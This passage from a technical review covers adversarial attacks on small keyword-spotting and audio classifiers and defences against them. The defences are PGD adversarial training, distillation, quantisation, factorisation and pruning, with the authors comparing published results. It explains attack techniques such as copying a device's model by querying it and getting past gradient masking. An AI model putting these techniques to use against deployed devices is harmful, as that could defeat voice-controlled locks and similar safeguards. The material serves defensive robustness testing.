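The maximum is the attacker's untargeted problem, and the minimum around it is the designer's, hence the name "min-max problem". Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a neural network, so PGD approximates it. For their keyword spotters, Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *VIC-KD*, used ε = 0.0015 and ten PGD steps of 0.0003. With those settings, a plain training step goes as follows:

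1. Draw a batch of clips, say 32, with their correct words.
2. Give each clip a random starting perturbation within the budget.
3. Freeze the weights and run the ten PGD steps, which push each δ towards a higher loss.
4. Freeze δ, run the network on x + δ, compute how the loss changes with every weight and update the weights once.
5. Discard δ, because the weights it was made for no longer exist.

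Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem. If δ is the worst perturbation, the slope of the loss at x + δ is also the slope of the worst-case loss, so the update reduces the worst-case loss. If the attack in step 3 is too weak to find the worst perturbation, the network learns to resist a less harmful one instead.

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so using ten steps per update makes training take roughly eleven times as much. That is a serious burden for a large model but manageable for the smaller keyword spotter in *VIC-KD*, which needs only 1.6 million multiplications per clip.

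### What to perturb, and by how much

Perturbing the features takes the least computation, because the program can compute them once and store them. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018) perturbed the MFCCs of a small Speech Commands network, which receives them directly as input. But some of the altered features may match no possible sound, and a small network has no capacity to spare for those. Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, instead put the log-mel calculation inside the training loop and perturbed the waveform. This is slower, but the perturbation size ε then applies to a signal that a microphone could pick up.

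The budget should come from the threat model. At ε = 0.0015, an FGSM perturbation is 36 dB below loud speech and 16 dB below quiet speech. The smart lock has to withstand a perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB, which for loud speech means ε = 0.01, nearly seven times as much. A fixed ε therefore trains the network too gently on loud clips. One remedy is to set ε separately for each clip:

ε = level of the clip × 10^(−SNR ÷ 20).

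A clip with a level of 0.05 and a target of 20 dB gets ε = 0.005.

The lock's attacker can only play a universal perturbation, whereas step 3 makes a new perturbation for every clip. Training still covers universal perturbations, because the inner maximum is taken over all perturbations whose entries are within ±ε. This prepares the model for a stronger attacker than the designer expects, which may reduce its accuracy. A variant that needs less computation would keep one perturbation for all clips and improve it slightly with each batch.

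The remaining choice is how much clean sound to include. Jati and colleagues made half of every batch clean. Guimarães and colleagues used TRADES, a method that runs each clip through the network twice and minimises

ℓ(h(x), y) + β · D(h(x + δ), h(x)).

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean clip. D measures how much the perturbation changes the class probabilities, and β (beta) sets the weight given to that change. A designer can raise β until accuracy on clean clips drops unacceptably.

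### Why random noise is a weak substitute

Most manufacturers already train their classifiers on altered clips. They mix in kitchen noise, add echoes or blank out random parts of the spectrogram so that the network doesn't depend on a single cue. They choose these changes without using the network's weights.

In the linear model from the first section, a calculated perturbation had about 126 times the typical effect of equally loud random noise. Equally loud noise will never do as much harm in training, because its effect would have to be about 126 standard deviations from average. The noise would need to be 42 dB louder to typically have the same effect. So a linear model that has learned to resist noise as loud as the speech can resist a calculated perturbation only if the perturbation is at least 42 dB quieter than the speech.

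Jati and colleagues tested training a model to resist perturbations on a network with 219,000 parameters that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. All attacks used a perturbation size of ε = 0.002, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 25% | 0% |
| With white noise | 95% | 17% | 0% |
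| With FGSM examples | 82% | 20% | 0% |
| With PGD examples, 10 steps | 92% | 73% | 43% |

Training with white noise improved clean accuracy slightly but did not protect against PGD attacks. The noise was very quiet because its strength was tied to ε, and louder noise might have helped a little.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four speech transcription models with a richer mixture of background noise, echoes and speed changes. The success rate of a targeted white-box attack fell from 88% to 74% on one model and from 98% to 96% on another, and the perturbations that succeeded against those two were about 3 dB louder. On the other two models, the attack still succeeded every time. Pizzi and colleagues conclude that such training improves adversarial robustness and should be routine. It should be, but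 mainly because it improves transcription of noisy speech. On the first model, it cut the word error rate in noise from 19.5% to 11.5%.

Training with adversarial perturbations can also help a small model handle accidental changes in the sound. In *Disentangled Training with Adversarial Examples for Robust Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2024), Wang, Wan and colleagues, including researchers from Meta, added these perturbations to a small keyword spotter's training data to prepare it for unfamiliar acoustic conditions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the spotter missed 40% fewer keywords than the best version trained without them.

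### Birdsong, city sounds and film music

The fullest test of that benefit is *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025). They trained two large networks on recordings of single birds and tested them on seven collections from unattended outdoor microphones, where species overlap and the background varies. They combined TRADES with small adversarial changes to the weights, and computed the input perturbations in a single step on the log-mel spectrogram. They chose ε = 0.1 using an eighth collection. Because they had rescaled the spectrograms to a standard deviation of one, this ε can't be compared with a limit on waveform perturbations.

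The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 when the model ranks every recording of a species above all the others. Averaged over the seven collections, it rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and to 0.42 for the other. On a noisy collection with many overlapping calls, it rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and 0.32. On one collection, neither network improved. The ordinary version left out both the weight changes and the input perturbations, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A second variant, which kept the weight changes but attacked the network's internal representation instead of its answer, gained less, so the choice of input attack seems to matter.

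Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, found instead that the training greatly reduced accuracy on clean sound. They trained six image-type networks on ESC-50 and UrbanSound8K with four kinds of spectrogram. Clean accuracy fell by between 7% and 29%, and the best UrbanSound8K model, at 91.4%, lost 26%. Two differences from the bird study may explain this. Their training loss counted only the perturbed clips, so it did not reward correct answers on clean ones. Their test clips also came from the same collections as the training clips, so there was little unfamiliar sound for the training to help with.

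With a limit on the total size of the perturbation, six attacks fooled the trained networks 49% to 59% of the time. Without the limit, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on every network. No training can withstand an attacker with no limit, so the size of the perturbations is a more useful measure than this success rate. To exceed 90%, the attacks needed perturbations 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before training. This increase of 3 to 9 dB may be enough to make some perturbations audible.

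*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests a network that rates film music for eight emotions, such as tension and tenderness. In every fifth pass through the data, the network trained on each batch twice, first clean and then perturbed. The correlation between its ratings and those of human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.67, but its average error hardly changed. Under attack, its error grew much less than that of a network trained only on clean data.

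A third network did about as well without training on adversarial examples. It described the music in seven terms that people use, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and based its emotion ratings only on those. The attack may have been weaker than its 1,000 steps suggest, because the step size was twice the budget, so each entry of the perturbation could only jump between the two ends of its range. The test set also had only 36 excerpts. Basing predictions on descriptions like these is still an interesting alternative to adversarial training, although someone has to label the training data with them.

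### What a small keyword spotter gains and loses

A robust classifier must give the same label to every allowed perturbed version of a clip. These versions form a box around the clip, and the boxes around "off" and "up" may be close together. Separating them can take a more complex boundary than separating the original clips, and a small network may be unable to represent it. The network may also have to ignore faint cues that help on clean sound but that a small perturbation can reverse. In the extreme case, adversarial training produces a model that gives every input the same label, as Mądry and colleagues saw with small image networks.

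Guimarães and colleagues provide the best measurement for keyword spotters. They trained two small networks and two very large ones on the twelve-class version of Speech Commands. They then tested all four at ε = 0.0015 with AutoAttack, here a combination of three gradient attacks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean: ordinary → adversarial training | Attacked: ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
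| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 95.0% → 93.7% | 2.7% → 79.3% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.4% → 94.7% | 3.1% → 80.3% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.1% → 97.6% | 9.4% → 93.8% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.9% → 98.0% | 6.5% → 94.8% |

The small networks lost 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points of clean accuracy, only slightly more than the large ones. Their limited capacity shows in the last column, where they score about 14 points lower than the large networks, though size may not be the only reason, since the large networks had also been trained on a great deal of other speech beforehand. For a product, raising accuracy on perturbed words from 3% to 80% easily justifies losing a point or two of clean accuracy. But one word in five is still misclassified under a perturbation much quieter than the one the lock has to withstand, and the keyword spotter on the NXP chip has fewer than half as many parameters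 as TC-ResNet.

Hardly any research from 2025 or 2026 tests adversarial training on a keyword spotter of this size. Dettmer and colleagues trained a much larger network to resist filters. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) uses the Speech Commands dataset but attacks a large transformer.

The closest recent example is a classifier of isolated Arabic letters, described by Zaatiti, Hajri and colleagues in *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025). A perturbation with ε = 0.05 cut its accuracy from about 65% to 32%. After training with PGD, a perturbation reduced accuracy by only 9%. Zaatiti and colleagues describe clean accuracy as preserved, but in their test results it fell from 66% to 59%. The classifier is small, but its input comes from a large speech model that no microcontroller could run.

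### Learning from a larger network

Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". For an unclear clip, the teacher might give 70% to "off" and 25% to "up", which gives the student more information than the label "off" alone. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes how stronger attacks ended early hopes that distillation alone would protect the student. Later work, it reports, attributed the protection to adversarial training and treated distillation as an efficient way to transfer it. The keyword spotter results are consistent with this, since accuracy under attack stayed below 10% after plain distillation, even from a robust teacher.

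*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) combines distillation with adversarial training. The student receives the perturbed input and is trained to match the teacher's output for the clean input. On images, the students clearly outperformed networks of the same design trained without a teacher. On keyword spotters, the same method reached 74% to 80% accuracy under attack, no better than adversarial training alone.

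VIC-KD, a method from Guimarães and colleagues, compares the student's and teacher's internal representations instead of their answers. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for a clip before choosing a word. The loss pushes the student's list for the perturbed clip toward the teacher's list for the clean one. Two further terms keep the lists for different clips from becoming alike and discourage different entries in a list from carrying the same information. VIC-KD also includes the TRADES loss.

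With this method, XVector reached 86.3% under attack and 96.4% on clean clips, regaining nearly all the clean accuracy it had lost through adversarial training. TC-ResNet reached 83.8% and 95.3%. Part of the improvement may not come from the teacher, because the students trained for 250 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the networks without a teacher, and also trained on clips with added noise, echoes and speed changes. When Guimarães and colleagues trained the rival distillation methods on the same altered clips, those methods also improved and overtook adversarial training alone. A designer should therefore try longer training and ordinary augmentation first, since neither needs a teacher.

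The teacher's own robustness made almost no difference. XVector scored 86.1% after learning from an ordinary WavLM teacher and 86.3% after learning from a robust one. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, offer a possible explanation from image research. They trained 60 copies of each of several networks, using different robust training methods, and counted the training images that every copy of a network misclassified under attack. All 60 copies of MobileNet-V2, a compact network, misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 images, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network.

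A large teacher can be confident about a difficult image because it detects a pattern that the student has no capacity to represent. The student can match that confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image, which an attacker can exploit. In audio, such a detail might be a background hum in one recording of "off". Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network, then compared two real teachers across five distillation methods. Students of the teacher that was unsure about difficult images averaged 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7%, even though that teacher was itself highly robust.

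To choose a teacher, developers could easily train one small network with PGD, list the training clips it still gets wrong under attack, and prefer the teacher whose probabilities on those clips are most spread out. Nobody has yet shown that this test works for keyword spotters.

### How the training fails, and how to notice

The confident teacher's students also showed robust overfitting. Their accuracy under attack peaked partway through training and then fell by 7 percentage points on average, even as it kept rising on the training images. Adversarial training without a teacher can also cause robust overfitting. The designer can catch it by running a short PGD attack on held-out clips after every training pass and keeping the weights with the highest accuracy under attack.

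Single-step training can fail more abruptly. FGSM always moves each sample by the full ε, so a network can learn a loss surface on which that one step does no harm but smaller or differently aimed steps still work. Accuracy under FGSM then rises sharply during training while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. Jati and colleagues' FGSM-trained network did not learn to resist even FGSM, and its failure was just as clear under PGD, where its accuracy was 0%.

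The bird classifiers trained by Heinrich and colleagues also show that testing with only a weak attack can overstate robustness. The training used single-step attacks at ε = 0.1. Under a ten-step PGD attack on their outputs at ε = 0.05, the classifiers scored below 0.01 on a scale where 1 means no loss of performance. When a PGD attack of the same size targeted the internal representation instead, the better classifier scored 0.56.

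A mismatch between the perturbation budget used in training and the device's real front end is harder to detect, because the model may still pass every laboratory test. Gain control can cause this mismatch by amplifying the perturbation along with soft speech. Running perturbed recordings through the device's own processing code and plotting accuracy against ε, measured at the microphone, can reveal it. If accuracy falls at a much smaller ε than in the laboratory, the training loop should apply gain control after adding the perturbation.

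Training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. PGD training gave Jati and colleagues' network 43% accuracy under a PGD attack, but only 9% under an attack that measures the perturbation by its total energy instead of its largest sample. They attribute the lower accuracy to this difference. However, the second attack also searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, however large that is. A tester should therefore report its success rate together with the SNR of the perturbations it needed against the trained network, because the rate means little alone.

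## Compressing the model and checking what that does to robustness

Designers usually do adversarial training on a server with 32-bit numbers, then compress the network to fit the product, so attackers face the compressed version. Studies disagree about whether compression makes a network easier to fool. Much of the disagreement probably comes from attacks that fail on 8-bit networks for technical reasons. Attacks that avoid this problem work about equally well on 8-bit and 32-bit networks, so 8-bit quantisation is best treated as neither a defence nor a serious weakness, though using 4 bits is riskier.

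### Three ways to shrink a network

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. For a value x between 0 and 1 and a size of n bits, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give one common rule:

Q(x, n) = round((2ⁿ − 1) · x) ÷ (2ⁿ − 1).

With 8 bits, 0.62 becomes 158 ÷ 255, or 0.6196, and the device only has to store the whole number 158. With 4 bits, 0.62 becomes 9 ÷ 15, or 0.6, an error about fifty times as large. Values outside the range 0 to 1 need scaling first.

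A designer can round the weights, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the values each layer computes for a given sound and passes to the next layer. In Jakuš and Džapo's keyword spotter, the weights take 108 kilobytes at 32 bits and a little over a quarter of that at 8. The first layer alone produces 96 × 18 × 32 = 55,296 activations per clip, which would take 216 kilobytes at 32 bits and 54 at 8. The microcontroller boards listed in *TinyML Security* have between 340 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of working memory, so rounding the activations can matter more than rounding the weights.

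The simplest method is to quantise the model after training. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding that quantisation causes, so that the network learns to tolerate it. Garai and Samui describe keyword spotters that perform almost as well at 8 bits as at full precision, and 4-bit versions that save up to 80% of the memory with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Low-rank factorisation replaces a large table of weights with smaller tables that multiply to nearly the same result. Take this table of nine weights:

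| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.3 |

Multiplying the column (2, 1, 3) by the row (1, 2, 3) reproduces every entry except the last, which comes out as 9. This requires storing six numbers instead of nine. One column and one row make a rank-1 approximation, and adding the products of k such pairs gives a rank-k approximation.

The program replaces an m by n table of weights, W, with U · diag(s) · V. U has k columns, V has k rows, and s is a list of k "singular values" that set the strength of each column-row pair. Storage changes from m · n numbers to k · (m + n + 1). The NXP keyword spotter has a layer of 64 by 128 weights, or 8,192, and at rank k = 16 it would need only 3,088. The saving depends on the shape of the layer. If the 18,432 weights of the spotter's second convolutional layer are arranged as a table of 96 by 192, rank 64 saves nothing, because U and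 V alone hold 64 × (96 + 192) = 18,432 numbers.

Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. For example, pruning half of the weights 0.8, −0.02, 0.3 and 0.01 leaves 0.8, 0, 0.3 and 0. Some further training usually recovers most of the lost accuracy. Scattered zeros save memory only if the file format omits them, so device makers often remove whole filters instead.

### How rounding erases or enlarges a perturbation

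Suppose one activation is 0.52 for a clean recording of "stop", and the device rounds activations to the nearest 0.1. The table shows what happens when a perturbation raises the activation slightly. The answer changes to "go" when the activation passes 0.53 in network A and 0.57 in network B.

| Perturbation adds | Exact value | Rounded value | A, exact | A, rounded | B, exact | B, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
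| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.5 | go | stop | stop | stop |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.6 | go | go | stop | go |

Rounding removes the change of 0.02, which would otherwise have made network A give a wrong answer. It increases the change of 0.04 to 0.1, which pushes network B over a boundary that the exact value would not have reached.

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) compared the first layer's activations for clean and attacked versions of 128 photographs, with and without rounding to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the relative difference between clean and attacked activations when the attack changed each pixel by at most about 3 of its 255 brightness steps, and increased it for larger attacks. A perturbation also tends to grow as it passes through a network. If each of five layers enlarges it by half, for example, it ends up 7.6 times as large. Rounding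 can therefore enlarge a perturbation in later layers that it would have erased at the input.

Their tests of a large image network show how clean accuracy can hide the damage.

| Bits | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

A maker who checked only clean accuracy would see almost no change at 5 bits. Lin and colleagues propose adding a penalty during training that discourages each layer from enlarging differences between inputs. The penalty keeps WᵀW, the weight table multiplied by its own transpose, close to the identity matrix. A layer for which WᵀW is exactly the identity doesn't stretch its input. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network reached 51.8% accuracy under attack and 95.8% on clean images. The penalty adds no work on the device, so it is worth trying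 on a keyword spotter, but these figures come from FGSM, which is a weak test.

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, also found on images that quantisation can improve or reduce robustness, depending on how strong the attack is. Testing at a single attack strength (ε) is therefore not enough to choose a bit depth.

### Compressed sound classifiers under attack

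Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the main study on compressing audio models. Besides their three keyword spotters, they trained two networks to recognise 19 kinds of surroundings, such as a bus, a café or a busy street, from three-second clips recorded on phones. The five networks took up between 1.8 and 33.3 megabytes before compression.

They first applied low-rank factorisation, using rank 16 for fully connected layers and rank 64 for convolutional ones, which reduced accuracy by less than 2% relative to the original. They then attacked the original and factorised versions with FGSM and 20-step PGD, at values of ε from 0.001 to 0.05. The results appear only as curves. At the higher values of ε, both versions made too many errors to be usable, so factorisation gave no useful protection.

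To test the effect of bit depth, Bhattacharya and colleagues quantised a trained, factorised keyword spotter that receives raw samples, without retraining it. They set ε at 0.001, 40 dB below fairly loud speech. The 16-bit version behaved like the 32-bit one, but the 8-bit and 4-bit versions made more errors under both FGSM and PGD. They suggest that the quantised networks have less capacity.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the increase is that quantising to 4 bits without retraining can make a network much less accurate even on clean sound, and those ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attack. The curves don't rule this out, because they show error under attack at each bit depth but not error on clean sound. The result is a good reason to test a 4-bit keyword spotter carefully, but it is weaker evidence that quantising to 8 bits makes a network easier to attack.

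### Training with noise in the singular values

Bhattacharya and colleagues also tried to make compression part of a defence. After every weight update, their program adds random noise to the singular values s in each factorised layer. In a 64 by 128 layer at rank 16, this changes 16 numbers instead of thousands. The trained classifier also adds noise when it runs, so the same clip gives slightly different probabilities each time. The device runs the network several times and averages the results.

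The training loss has three terms:

α · ℓ(c̄(x), y) + β · (average difference between passes) + γ · D(c̄(x), c̄(x + δ)).

Here c̄ is the list of class probabilities averaged over the passes, and α, β and γ are weights that add up to 1. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean clip. The second penalises disagreement between passes with different noise, so a few passes are enough. The third works like the second term of TRADES, applied to the averaged probabilities.

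About three passes gave good overall accuracy. Three passes of a network like Jakuš and Džapo's would take about 11 milliseconds on the NXP chip with the accelerator and about 0.7 seconds without it. Their software stores the model as fixed arrays in flash memory, so a device using this defence would need a way to change the singular values between passes.

Under FGSM, the method did better than three rivals: distillation, training on added adversarial examples, and an earlier method that adds noise to the network's inputs and activations. Under PGD, its protection weakened as ε grew. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the resilience to randomness that makes the gradient hard to estimate. An attacker can get around that by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Anyone testing this defence should use such an attack, because following a single noisy gradient could make the network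 look more robust than it is.

The results of the room test were mixed. It compared each normally trained network with its noise-trained version in eight set-ups (four loudspeaker placements, each tested with two different microphones). The table shows the number of set-ups in which the noise-trained version had a lower error rate.

| Network | Under untargeted FGSM | Under the untargeted grey-box attack |
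|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Log-mel | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Many of these differences are small and may be due to chance. Still, the log-mel network, which is closer to what most products use, generally did worse under FGSM after the special training. The training helped most clearly when there was no attack. With distant speech and the cheaper microphone, the error rate fell from 62% to 30% for the raw-sample network and from 60% to 29% for the log-mel one. But with distant speech and the better microphone, the log-mel network's error rate rose from 17% to 23%.

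### Why 8-bit networks can look safer

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, found nearly the opposite about quantisation. They ran ten attacks on 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small networks, and the 8-bit versions were generally the most robust. They used the quantisation rules of TensorFlow Lite Micro, a common program for running networks on microcontrollers.

Costa and Pinto tested their networks only on images. The networks classified everyday objects in the CIFAR-10 photographs, detected people, and identified diseases on coffee plants. The benchmark suite that supplied the first two tasks also includes sound tasks, but they chose images because the effects of attacks and defences are easy to see.

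The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the 32-bit network scored 88.3% and the 8-bit one 87.5%. "Direct" means that the attack targeted the network being tested. "Transferred" means that it targeted the 32-bit network, and the resulting images were then fed to the 8-bit one.

| Attack | 32-bit, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates gradients from probabilities) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
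| Square (tries random patches, limit per pixel) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (sees only final answers) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA (sees only final answers) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool (white-box, smallest change) | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack (several strong attacks combined) | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

The last column suggests that the gain from quantisation is smaller than it appears in the first two rows. The Square attack left the 8-bit network with 82.3% accuracy when it worked on that network directly, but only 29.9% when it worked on the 32-bit version first. A direct attack should do at least as well because it can measure the actual target. When it does much worse, gradient masking is the likely cause.

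Rounding produces masking because it turns a smooth slope into a staircase. On a flat step, the gradient is exactly zero and gives the attack no direction. At the edge of a step, the gradient doesn't exist. ZOO shows how this defeats an attack that sees only probabilities. It estimates the slope for one pixel by trying a slightly higher and a slightly lower value:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) ÷ 2h.

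If the network rounds both values to the same result, the estimate is zero and ZOO does not change the pixel. On the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, the average change ZOO made to the images was zero, so the 87.5% in the table is the clean accuracy. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small differences of this kind and found that 70% of the values were zero for the 32-bit network and 88% for the 8-bit one.

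Bernhard and colleagues had already found severe gradient masking in networks with quantised activations, but not in networks with only quantised weights. This makes sense because the perturbation passes through the activations, so rounding them adds steps to the network's response to its input. Rounding the weights only changes the slope of that response a little. A designer who quantises only the weights can therefore test the compressed network with ordinary PGD.

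For a network with rounded activations, a tester can use the straight-through estimator, which rounds normally when computing the output but treats the rounding as if it had no effect when computing the gradient. This gives the attack a usable direction. However, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, found that an attack of this kind can overestimate the robustness of a speech recogniser protected by a quantising audio codec.

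Costa and Pinto recognise that masking occurs, but they also argue that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary, citing as evidence that attacks using only the network's final answers needed larger changes on 8-bit networks. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary attack's average change, measured by total size, rose from 0.19 at 32 bits to 1.38 at 8 bits. Yet the transferred AutoAttack images had an average change of only 0.17 and reduced the same 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. So a small change was enough for most images, and the Boundary attack had failed to find it.

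DeepFool transferred poorly for a different reason. It searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, so its images end up just past the decision boundary of the 32-bit network. Shifting that boundary slightly or rounding the input a little can make the classification correct again, but an attacker can overcome this with a slightly larger change.

### Attacking a copy of the model

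Attackers can also get around the stepped outputs of a quantized network, which disrupt gradient calculations, by training a copy of the network. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who sees only the final answers of an 8-bit image classifier but can feed it digital images in place of the camera's. The attacker submits 50,000 images, records the answers and trains a 32-bit network to reproduce them. The copies agreed with the CIFAR-10 target on about 83% of images. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the copy, where gradients work normally, and uses the perturbed images on the target.

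PGD on the copy cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47.3 percentage points. The best rival attack that used class probabilities, a version of Square with a limit on total size, lowered accuracy by 19.7 points in the study by Costa and Pinto. That comparison leaves out the two attacks that use only the network's final answers. They caused drops of 81.0 and 74.5 points but need thousands of queries for each image. The budgets also differ, and Huckelberry and colleagues took the rival figures from the earlier study instead of rerunning those attacks.

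The 32-bit version of the same network is a more informative comparison. The copied-model attack cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, a drop of 44.6 points. With 1,000 test images, that is too close to the 8-bit network's 47.3-point drop to show a difference. The two drops suggest that quantisation made hardly any difference once the attack could avoid the staircase, although Huckelberry and colleagues present the attack as exploiting a weakness specific to quantised hardware. Under the Square attack with a per-pixel limit, by contrast, accuracy had fallen by 82.2 points at 32 bits and 5.2 points at 8 bits.

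The copied-model attack was much weaker in person detection, causing a drop of at most 12.7 points, compared with 26.4 for Square. The copies were less accurate on this task, and a two-class classifier has only one wrong class that an attack can push an input into.

Copying a model by querying it takes little time. On three microcontroller boards, 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours. For a keyword spotter, playing 50,000 one-second clips through a loudspeaker would take about 14 hours, and the Speech Commands dataset has more than enough clips. An attacker who reads the weights out of a purchased device can skip the queries.

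### What a keyword-spotting test would need

Huckelberry and colleagues worked only with images. The closest model for an equivalent test on sound is a study of electrical brain activity, which, like sound, changes over time. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) studied small networks that use recordings from 22 electrodes to classify which of four movements a person is imagining. They kept the data, the network and the attack the same and changed only the compression. The table shows one network's accuracy, including under 20-step PGD with five random starts.

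| Version | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 8-bit, quantised after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Compression made almost no difference to robustness as long as the network still worked. The heavily pruned network in the last row lost only 2 points of accuracy under attack, but it was barely better than guessing among the four classes before the attack. Reporting only the drop in accuracy would therefore be misleading.

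Their check for masking compares the damage from transferred and direct attacks. Perturbations made for the 32-bit network did 99.4% as much damage to the 8-bit version as a direct attack, and 99.7% in the other direction. If useless gradients had been making the direct attack on the 8-bit network fail, the transferred attack would have done clearly more damage. The gradients of the two versions also pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Costa and Pinto, however, report a similarity of 0.00 for two of their three networks, even at 16 bits. Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights so little that this looks more like a measurement problem than an effect of quantisation.

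Pruning half the weights changed the gradients more, but transferred attacks still did 93% to 96% as much damage as direct ones, a reduction far too small to count as a defence. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) reports that light pruning of image networks often improved accuracy under attack, but that average robustness fell as the pruning rate rose.

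A keyword-spotting version of this test should start with one trained network and make 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies that share a front end. The tester first records clean accuracy at each bit depth, the figure missing from the curves by Bhattacharya and colleagues. The attacks should then alter the waveform at several SNRs and include:

- PGD on each version, with the straight-through estimator for rounded activations
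- the same perturbations transferred between versions in both directions
- PGD on a copy trained only from the device's final answers
- an attack that needs no gradients
- random noise at the same level

The best estimate of a version's robustness is its lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. With 4,000 test clips, each figure would be accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points, so the test could detect a difference of a few points between the 8-bit and 32-bit versions.

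Testers also need to run the saved perturbations on the real chip, since its arithmetic may differ from that of the server simulation. Rehman and Shafique did this with a small Nvidia computer, where the 8-bit networks gave the same answer as the simulation in 95% to 98% of cases. One network took twice as long at 8 bits as at 32, probably because some of its layers still ran at 32 bits and the computer had to convert repeatedly between formats.

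A designer can be fairly confident that quantising a hardened network to 8 bits won't undo the hardening. Costa and Pinto applied four training-based defences, including adversarial training, to 32-bit image networks and then quantised them. Whenever a defence worked at 32 bits, it also worked at 16 and 8. After PGD training, the CIFAR-10 network scored 82.2% on clean images at 32 bits and 81.8% at 8. Some defences worked at 8 bits but failed at 32, which could again result from masking. A designer should therefore make sure the 32-bit network is robust before quantising it, then test both versions.

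### Switching precision at random

In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) defend speech transcription by varying numerical precision. For each recording, the recogniser picks FP32, FP16 or BF16 at random. FP32 is the usual 32-bit format. FP16 and BF16 both take 16 bits, but FP16 stores more digits than BF16, while BF16 covers as wide a range as FP32. A perturbation calculated for one format may fail in another because small rounding differences add up through a large network.

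The table covers four recognisers trained in FP32 and 100 perturbed recordings for each. It gives the share of transcripts that differed from the attacker's chosen sentence.

| Recogniser | FP32 (attacked format) | FP16 | BF16 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on wav2vec 2.0 | 0% | 28% | 83% | 39% |
| Encoder-decoder | 0% | 48% | 77% | 41% |
| Transformer | 0% | 35% | 57% | 31% |
| Whisper | 0% | 72% | 61% | 44% |

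Random switching hardly changed most recognisers' accuracy on clean speech. The worst case was an encoder-decoder trained in FP16, whose word error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%.

Switching randomly among three formats offers limited protection because it picks the attacked format a third of the time. The measure also overstates the protection, because it counts an attack as failed if a single word is wrong. With random switching, the wav2vec 2.0 recogniser's output differed from the attacker's sentence by only 11% of the words on average. The figures don't show how often the recogniser recovered what the speaker had really said, which is what matters when someone tells a robot to stop.

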